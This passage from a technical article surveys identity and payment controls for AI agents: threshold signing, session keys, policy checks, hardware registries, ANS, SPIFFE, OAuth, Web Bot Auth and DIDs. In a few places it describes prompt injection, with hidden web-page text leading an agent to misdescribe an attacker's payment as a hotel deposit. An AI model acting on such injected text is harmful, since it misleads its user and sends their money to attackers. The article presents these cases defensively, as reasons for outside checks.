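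These schemes make the organisation a certificate authority for its own servers. An agent can keep its DID on a blockchain and still depend on the root certificates of the chipmaker and the cloud provider. The certificates also don't protect against the provider's staff or a court order that the provider must obey in secret.

### Threshold signing

Running an agent on several cloud providers makes key theft more likely if each provider holds the whole key. Threshold signing splits the key into shares, and the machines use their shares to sign together without any of them ever holding the whole key. Shamir Secret Sharing also splits the key, but a machine has to reassemble it before signing.

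The idea is easiest to follow with two machines and a Schnorr signature, the type on which Ed25519 is based. The first machine holds *a* and the second holds *b*, with *sk* = *a* + *b*. For each message they choose secret random numbers *k*₁ and *k*₂, exchange public values derived from them, and compute a hash *e* that covers those values, the public key and the message. Each sends back its part of the signature:

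*s*₁ = *k*₁ + *e* · *a*

*s*₂ = *k*₂ + *e* · *b*

Adding the parts gives

*s* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ = (*k*₁ + *k*₂) + *e* · *sk*

which is a normal signature by the full key. (All the sums are modulo a fixed number.) Real protocols add steps to stop a dishonest machine from choosing its random number after seeing the other's. ECDSA needs more elaborate protocols because its formula involves dividing by the random number.

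A thief who copies *a* learns nothing useful about *sk*. The machines can also refresh their parts, for example every night, by agreeing on a random number *d* and replacing *a* with *a* + *d* and *b* with *b* − *d*. The public key stays the same, but a thief who stole *a* on Monday and the refreshed *b* on Tuesday can't combine them to get *sk*. With two-out-of-three signing, the agent can keep working if one machine fails.

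Unlike a multisig wallet, threshold signing needs no smart contract, so it works with did:key and web certificates. But the machines have to exchange messages, which makes signing slower. If a protocol needs two round trips of 50 milliseconds each, they add about a tenth of a second per signature.

Splitting a key between two machines gives little protection if the second machine signs every request from the first. Malware on the agent's machine could then get a full signature without stealing the second part of the key. The second machine should therefore check each request against its own rules, and a different person or company should control it.

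### Session keys and spending limits

If Maria's money is in a smart-contract account, she can give the agent a session key, which the account's code accepts only for certain payments. For each payment, the contract checks the signature, expiry time, recipient and amount. It also keeps a running total, so it can enforce the overall limit that Maria's signed mandate only states, even if several sub-agents spend from the account.

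Suppose the account holds €5,000 in digital currency. Maria's session key for trip-agent-7 lasts until Friday at 18:00 and can pay only a hotel, an airline and a luggage shop. It can spend €80 a day and €200 in total. On Tuesday the agent spends €74 on a suitcase, and just after midnight a thief copies the key. The most the thief can spend is

min(balance, remaining total, daily limit × days left)

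= min(5,000, 200 − 74, 80 × 3) = €126

| Stolen key | Maria removes it on Wednesday night | Maria never notices |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Up to €5,000 | Up to €5,000 |
| Session key | Up to €80 | Up to €126 |

With the unrestricted key, the thief can empty the account in one transaction, so a quick response may not help. The session key doesn't let the thief send the €126 to their own account, so to gain anything they would have to buy something from one of the three businesses and collect it, or get a refund in another form.

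The contract has to cover every way of moving money. On Ethereum, many tokens have an "approve" function that lets another address withdraw funds later. If the contract counts only direct transfers, a thief could approve their own address and withdraw the money afterwards. Ethereum also lets an ordinary account adopt a contract's rules, but the account's original private key can still bypass them. That key therefore shouldn't be on the agent's machine.

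Session keys limit only the payments an agent signs. If the agent uses the same key to log in to the hotel, the thief can still read or cancel Maria's bookings. Conventional payment systems can set similar limits, for instance through a virtual card with a low maximum, and these work for an agent that authenticates with a certificate.

### Checks outside the model

A policy check can address theft and misuse together. The agent has no signing key. It sends a structured request, such as "pay €74 to this shop for order 1182", to separate software that signs only if the request complies with Maria's rules. A thief who takes over the agent can send requests, but they go through the same check. The agent must not be able to edit the rules or reach the key by another route.

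Two simple rules might require Maria's approval for any payment to a new recipient and for any payment that brings the day's total above €50. The second rule uses the daily total because a limit on each payment alone would let an attacker split €200 into ten payments of €20. In the Grok case, a rule requiring approval for large payments to unfamiliar addresses would probably have stopped the transfer.

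When the agent asks Maria to approve a payment, her phone should show the recipient and amount taken from the transaction itself. If it shows the agent's summary instead, hidden text on a web page could make the agent describe a payment to an attacker as a hotel deposit. Approval also takes time, so the agent may miss a cheap seat while she sleeps. Automatic rules should handle routine purchases and leave only unusual ones to her, so that she doesn't start approving requests without reading them.

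None of this catches every bad decision. An agent misled into booking the wrong hotel for €45 could stay within all of Maria's rules.

### A registry based on hardware

Christopher Drake's *Agent Identity Registry System* (2026) proposes making hardware part of an agent's identity. It describes a central registry that gives each agent a permanent identifier and records which keys can prove control of it. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anybody can submit to the IETF. Version 05, dated 27 October 2026, is an individual submission with "Experimental" as its intended status. No IETF stream has adopted it, which would be the first step towards publication, and it expires on 30 April 2027 unless Drake replaces it.

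The registry sorts keys into five tiers. The top two are for physical TPMs and for smart cards or security tokens, and each such device can only ever support one identity. The other tiers cover secure enclaves, virtual TPMs and ordinary software keys, which an operator can often create in any number.

To register an agent with a TPM, a company called a registrar goes through these steps.

1. It checks the manufacturer's certificate for a key unique to that chip against a list of accepted manufacturers' roots.
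2. It sends the chip a challenge that only the holder of that unique key can answer, and has the chip create a separate signing key in the same session. This proves that both keys are in one chip.
3. It asks the registry whether the chip has already supported another identity.

This would make Sybil identities more expensive. At the median fee, the operator who posted 800 top ratings from 80 wallets on Base would have paid about $2. If a service accepted ratings only from the top two tiers, the operator would need 80 devices, costing $2,400 at an illustrative $30 each. But a company running a thousand agents on one server would normally get only one top-tier identity from the server's TPM.

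The registry replaces web CAs with other authorities. A manufacturer whose root key leaked could no longer vouch for its chips. Drake acknowledges that a dishonest registrar could label software keys as hardware keys without the central registry detecting it. An agent whose only device breaks permanently loses control of its identity, so the owner should register a second device in advance. Drake also states that malware on the agent's machine may still be able to use the protected key.

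The draft's claims have become more cautious. In the May version, Drake wrote that tying identities to hardware would make large-scale identity fraud "economically infeasible", and included enclaves and virtual TPMs as suitable hardware. In the October version, Drake claims scarcity only for the top two tiers. Drake's own company, 1id.com, runs a beta version, but the draft gives no user numbers. The company still uses an older method in place of step 2, which it has tried only in a proof of concept on four TPMs.

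## How do systems that keep certificates compare?

Drake's registry would replace web CAs with chipmakers and registrars. Other developers keep the CAs, or a company's own login server, and add what agents need. For example, the airline could name its agents under booking.example, and Maria could approve her agent's access on the hotel's login page.

### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) gives an agent a name based on a web domain and records its registration in a public log. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, contributed to the design. Under *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), the airline would register version 1.0.0 of an agent at seats.booking.example as follows.

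1. The airline sends a registration authority (RA) the domain name, the version number, at least one service address and a new public key.
2. The RA runs the same ACME domain check that web CAs use.
3. The airline gets two certificates. A public CA signs an ordinary server certificate for the domain, and a private CA signs an identity certificate for the name ans://v1.0.0.seats.booking.example.
4. The RA sends a signed record of the registration to a transparency log, which stores it in a Merkle tree.
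5. The airline publishes DNS records that link to the log entry and contain a hash of its server certificate.

When one ANS agent calls another, it presents its identity certificate, so the agent being called also learns who is calling. The identity certificate comes from a private CA because the CA/Browser Forum's rules forbid names of this type in publicly trusted server certificates. Anyone who wants to check one needs the private CA's root. The ANS software installs the root automatically, but whoever uses it is still relying on a second, smaller system like the Web PKI. Courtney and colleagues hope for many competing RAs under a body like the CA/Browser Forum.

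The client decides how much to check. At the Bronze level it checks only the server certificate. At Silver it also compares the certificate with the hash in the DNS, if the domain uses DNSSEC, which signs DNS records. At Gold it also verifies the log entry. A dishonest CA could fool a Bronze client but not a Silver one, because the attacker would also have to change the airline's signed DNS records.

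Someone who takes over the airline's domain account could pass all three checks by registering their own version. The RA must then revoke the airline's registration, because the domain appears to have a new owner. A client would see the change in the log only if it read the history. A client that can't reach the log falls back to Silver, so an attacker who blocks the log can weaken the check unless the agent supplies its own copy of the log's receipt.

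Courtney and colleagues introduce ANS with the example of a payment agent deciding whether to send $50,000 to an invoicing agent. An impostor has set up a look-alike domain with a valid certificate. ANS only partly solves this, because the impostor could register the look-alike domain with ANS too. The real supplier can add its Legal Entity Identifier, which would help a payer who already knows that number, but the field is optional and most businesses don't have one.

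According to Courtney and colleagues, the ANS log proves which version of an agent's software the operator declared and when. They list proof of what is actually running as future work. An operator who replaced the language model without registering a new version could therefore keep using the old certificate. Sine (2026), who is GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, goes further in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, writing that businesses can use ANS to verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version.

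One company may run both the RA and the log, and could then forge a registration with no independent check. Courtney and colleagues suggest publishing the log's root hash on a public ledger as a partial remedy. This would expose a company that rewrote or backdated old entries, but a new false registration would still look valid.

The design also creates work for operators, since every change to an agent's code or configuration requires a new registration. The target for an RA is 1,000 registrations an hour, with a median time of under two minutes. An operator with 500 agents that each change four times a day would need

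500 × 4 = 2,000 registrations a day

or two hours of an RA's capacity at that rate.

### Workload identity

SPIFFE identifies programs inside a company's systems. When one of the airline's agents starts, it requests an identity from a helper program on the same machine. The helper checks facts that the agent can't easily fake, such as which user account it runs under and which software image it started from. If these match a rule the airline's administrators wrote, the airline's private CA signs a certificate for a name such as spiffe://booking.example/seat-agent. The certificate might last an hour, and the helper renews it automatically.

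The agent doesn't need a stored password to get its first certificate, so malware has one less secret to find. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a company can run thousands of copies of one agent this way without enrolling each copy by hand. HashiCorp has built SPIFFE support into Vault, its widely used program for storing secrets. But the certificate authenticates the container the agent runs in, and a hostile web page can mislead the agent without changing the container.

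The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) works on standards for programs that call one another across systems. One proposal submitted to the group, AIMS, combines existing standards into a design that covers the whole life of an agent's identity. Otsuka and colleagues found in April that its security sections were still unfinished.

### OAuth and the second agent

OAuth starts with the user's permission. Maria logs in to the hotel's site and approves what her agent may do, and the hotel's login server gives the agent an access token. With an extension called token exchange, the token can name both of them:

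```json
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "trip-agent-7" },
  "aud": "hotel.example",
  "scope": "book-room"
}
```

The "sub" field names the user, and "act" names the agent acting for her. The token works only at hotel.example and only for booking a room. The OpenID Foundation's report, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, recommends this kind of token.

The difficulty begins when Maria's agent passes the task to another company's agent. If the second agent uses its own token, the hotel can't tell that it is acting for Maria. If it borrows her agent's token, the hotel can't tell the two agents apart. It should get a new token that names everyone involved, but the hotel's login server has to recognise the second company's agent before it can issue one. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, reduces the problem to whose token arrives at the service.

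Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles only one step of delegation well. They also doubt one of the OpenID report's methods, in which the login server contacts the user separately to ask for approval, because agents can make requests faster than people can answer them.

### Signed web requests and agent cards

Web Bot Auth lets a website check which service sent an automated request. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 57.4% of web requests come from machines. Many websites have identified bots by a line of text in the request, which any other bot can copy. Under Web Bot Auth, a company that runs agents publishes its public keys in a file at a fixed place on its domain. Its software adds a signature to each request, covering the receiving site's name and an expiry time, and a header with the location of the keys. The website fetches the file and uses the keys to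 check the signature. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) defines the header and the file's format and location.

The shop downloads the keys over HTTPS, so it depends on domain names and CAs as it would with did:web. In both designs, the domain's owner publishes keys that aren't in a certificate. Web Bot Auth is simpler for the shop because it doesn't need a DID resolver, but a DID document can state what each key is for.

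The operator of an A2A agent can sign its agent card, which is the agent's description of itself, so that a customer can detect if a directory has altered it. But anyone can copy a signed card, so the signature doesn't show who is at the other end of the connection. The customer also has to find out whose key made the signature, usually by fetching the key from the operator's domain. Otsuka and colleagues rate A2A as only a partial solution, with gaps in how long tokens last, what they allow and how users consent.

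### After the November meeting

The IETF held its 127th meeting in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026. The OAuth working group had already held virtual meetings in September on whether its old assumptions still hold for agents. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) cautions that the proposals under discussion were at different stages and that discussing a proposal doesn't make it a standard.

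In San Francisco, the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session on what an OAuth client identifier identifies. It can refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it, and Flanagan observes that people have often failed to distinguish the two. If an agent starts a sub-agent, the hotel may need to know about the software, the copy or neither.

Another session, AUDIT, dealt with tracing what agents do under delegated authority. It was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to discuss whether a topic needs a working group. The agenda allowed no presentations of draft solutions and reserved half an hour for discussing the proposed group's scope and charter. A common IETF standard for tracing a purchase through several agents will therefore take some time.

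| System | Who vouches for the agent | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ANS | An RA and two CAs | Linux Foundation project since 10 November, with draft specifications |
| SPIFFE | The company's private CA | In production; WIMSE is still working on wider standards |
| OAuth | The operator of a login server | Established for single delegations; proposals for agents at various stages |
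| Web Bot Auth | The owner of a domain | IETF working-group draft, dated September |
| Signed A2A cards | The owner of the signing key | Available in A2A, which leaves identity to other systems |

### What each side can claim

Supporters of public registries can point out that a programmer with no company or domain can pay a small fee to register an agent that anyone can look up, and no RA can refuse them. The record also survives changes that would end an ANS registration. If an ANS operator lets its domain lapse, the RA treats repeated failures of the domain check as a security problem and revokes the agent's registrations, whereas an ERC-8004 agent would keep its number and ratings. Owners also control their records without relying on an issuer, although this is truer of ERC-1056 than of ERC-8004, whose code somebody can replace.

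The first argument for certificates is that they use recognisable names. Sine argues that the DNS made the web usable by letting people recognise a name such as Amazon.com, and that a software travel agent must also be able to tell an airline's real booking system from an imitation. Neither a did:key string nor a token number helps it do this. The people responsible for a certificate system are also easier to identify. When DigiNotar failed, browser makers and a court could act against a known company, while in June developers were still asking who had deployed the ERC-8004 registry on Base. Nearly every web server and programming language already supports certificates, whereas a hotel's resolver may not support the DID method Maria chose.

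Revocation is a weaker argument for certificates than it seems, because it protects only clients that check whether a certificate has been revoked. This is true even under the ANS targets, which say a revoked identity certificate should appear in the private CA's records within five minutes, faster than the deadlines for public CAs.

With methods such as did:webvh and KERI, Maria authorises her own key changes, as she would on a blockchain, but pays no transaction fees and doesn't depend on validators. Her agent can also keep its identity when it changes domains. In September, the Trust over IP Foundation demonstrated OpenVTC, a project that uses did:webs to connect KERI with other DID systems, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF Newsletter #65* (2026).

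The middle way also has drawbacks. Someone has to run witnesses or compare logs, and fewer developers know the software. These methods may also stay outside the mainstream for longer. The same newsletter reports that the group behind DIDComm, a protocol for messages between DID holders, chose to write a new version at the Decentralized Identity Foundation rather than move part of its work to the IETF.

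### Agents inside one company

Suppose the airline runs 1,000 copies of its seat agent, and each has to call the airline's booking database. The airline decides which programs are genuine and runs the service that checks them, so it doesn't need an identity system without a single issuer. It can use SPIFFE certificates, which cost nothing per copy.

If each certificate lasts an hour and comes with a new key, a stolen key is also useless within the hour. The airline still has to protect its private CA, since an intruder who controls it can create an identity for any program in the company.

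Certificates identify the program calling the database, and the airline can use OAuth tokens to record which employee or customer that program is calling for. A DID becomes useful when an agent signs something that outsiders will check later, such as a booking that a hotel may dispute in a year. Even then, the airline could use an ordinary certificate and a trusted timestamp instead.

### A shop and a stranger's agent

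Now suppose Maria's agent wants to buy a suitcase from a shop she has never used. Each system gives the shop different information.

| System | What the shop learns |
|---|---|
| ANS | The domain and declared version of the agent |
| SPIFFE | Nothing, unless it accepts the root of the operator's private CA |
| OAuth | What Maria approved, if the shop accepts her login provider or she opens an account |
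| Web Bot Auth | Which domain's owner sent the request |
| Signed A2A card | Which key signed the agent's description |
| DID with a mandate | Which DID gave the agent permission, and its limits |

If Maria uses an agent from a large platform, Web Bot Auth is probably the easiest choice. The shop can recognise the platform's domain and complain to the platform about abuse. But the shop can't tell Maria from the platform's other customers, and it doesn't learn how much she allowed the agent to spend. According to *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026), the new identity systems identify a visitor without establishing whether to let it in.

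If the agent runs on Maria's phone under her own control, she may have no domain for ANS or Web Bot Auth. Her agent can instead use a DID and show a mandate she signed. This is the best case for DIDs, because the shop can check her permission without an account or a shared login provider. The shop still needs her bank or a payment company to confirm that she can pay. If a payment company guarantees the payment, the shop may not need to know her name.

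Some agents won't identify themselves. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, notes that some cloud agents now sign their requests, while others work through the customer's own browser or app and look like the customer. A shop that rejected every unsigned request would therefore reject human customers too. Loosemore recommends checking the operator's signature and the user's permission when software presents them, and limiting risky actions in every case. The shop might cap order sizes, ask Maria to confirm anything unusual, and send her a receipt with a way to cancel. These limits also help when an attacker has taken over an agent with a valid identity.

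### An agent paid on-chain

Blockchain payments often don't require blockchain identities. For example, a translation agent might charge two cents a page through x402, the protocol for paying for individual web requests.

1. A customer's agent asks for a translation.
2. The translator's server replies with the price and the blockchain address to pay.
3. The customer's agent signs a payment to that address.
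4. The server, or a company acting for it, checks the payment, submits it to the blockchain and delivers the page.

The signature shows that the payer controls the money, so the translator doesn't need to know who the customer is. The customer does need to know that the address belongs to the translator, and a web certificate protects the address because it arrives over HTTPS. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* lists x402 and Web Bot Auth among the standards its services build on, pairing payments that can settle on a blockchain with identities based on domain names.

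An on-chain record can provide a second check. If the translator has published its payment address as the agentWallet in ERC-8004, an attacker with a false certificate can't change that entry. The customer has to know the agent's number beforehand, because an attacker could otherwise supply a different one along with the false address. The extra check is worth more here than for card payments, because nobody can normally reverse a blockchain transfer. It also has a price. At the AgentDID researchers' estimate of $0.88 for registering an agent's key on Ethereum, the translator would have to sell

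0.88 / 0.02 = 44 pages

to cover the cost, though cheaper blockchains charge much less.

The case for a registry is much stronger when a smart contract makes the decision. For example, a contract might hold $500 until an agent finishes a large translation, then pay the agent. The contract can read the agentWallet in the same transaction as the payment, but it can't open a website and check its certificate. If the agent has replaced its wallet in the meantime, the contract will pay the new one.

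That convenience is risky because a thief who steals the agent's token can set a new wallet and collect every pending payment. The contract could instead fix the address when the customer places the order. Stealing the token later then wouldn't affect that payment, but the translator couldn't redirect it if somebody stole the original wallet's key.

### Are DIDs replacing certificates?

So far, developers are adding DIDs alongside certificates. The two main agent protocols, MCP and A2A, don't require DIDs. According to Trent, MCP's authorisation is based on OAuth 2.1 and restricts each token to one service. A2A has been a Linux Foundation project since June 2025. In late September 2026, Google moved it into the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and already hosted MCP. The two protocols still have no common identity system.

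Several large companies have backed systems based on domain names. Web Bot Auth began as a proposal, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google. An IETF working group has since replaced it with its own draft. On 27 May, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched DNS-AID, which publishes agents' addresses in the DNS, with Cloudflare, GoDaddy and Equinix among the first members. The foundation announced plans for ANS on 23 June and launched that project on 10 November with the support of 11 organisations.

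ANS has some early use. The Linux Foundation says that AGNTCY's agent directory can verify ANS identities. Cisco started AGNTCY, and the Linux Foundation took it over in July 2025, with Dell, Google Cloud, Oracle and Red Hat joining as founding members (Linux Foundation, 2025). The directory's support for ANS doesn't show how many agents have registered, though, and Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* still describes the specifications as drafts.

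Public support for a protocol is a poor guide to how widely it is used. In *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, Edwards (2026) compared downloads and programming activity as of 19 November and found that the most heavily announced protocols were often not the most widely used. Web Bot Auth led the identity projects in downloads. Edwards runs two companies, including the DID company cheqd, so this finding goes against Edwards's commercial interest. Downloads are still an imperfect measure, because automated systems may fetch the same package many times.

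Edwards also finds that no system is clearly best at proving whom an agent acts for and what that person allowed. Web Bot Auth doesn't cover this, and OAuth works poorly once several agents are involved, so DIDs and verifiable credentials could fill this gap. KYA-OS uses both for delegation but lets services at its first level keep their existing login tokens.

ANS instead adds DIDs to a certificate system. An operator can already attach a DID to its registration as extra evidence of who it is, but the domain and the two certificates remain compulsory. Courtney and colleagues list did:web, did:ethr and on-chain identifiers as future additions that could help an agent keep its reputation from one version to the next.
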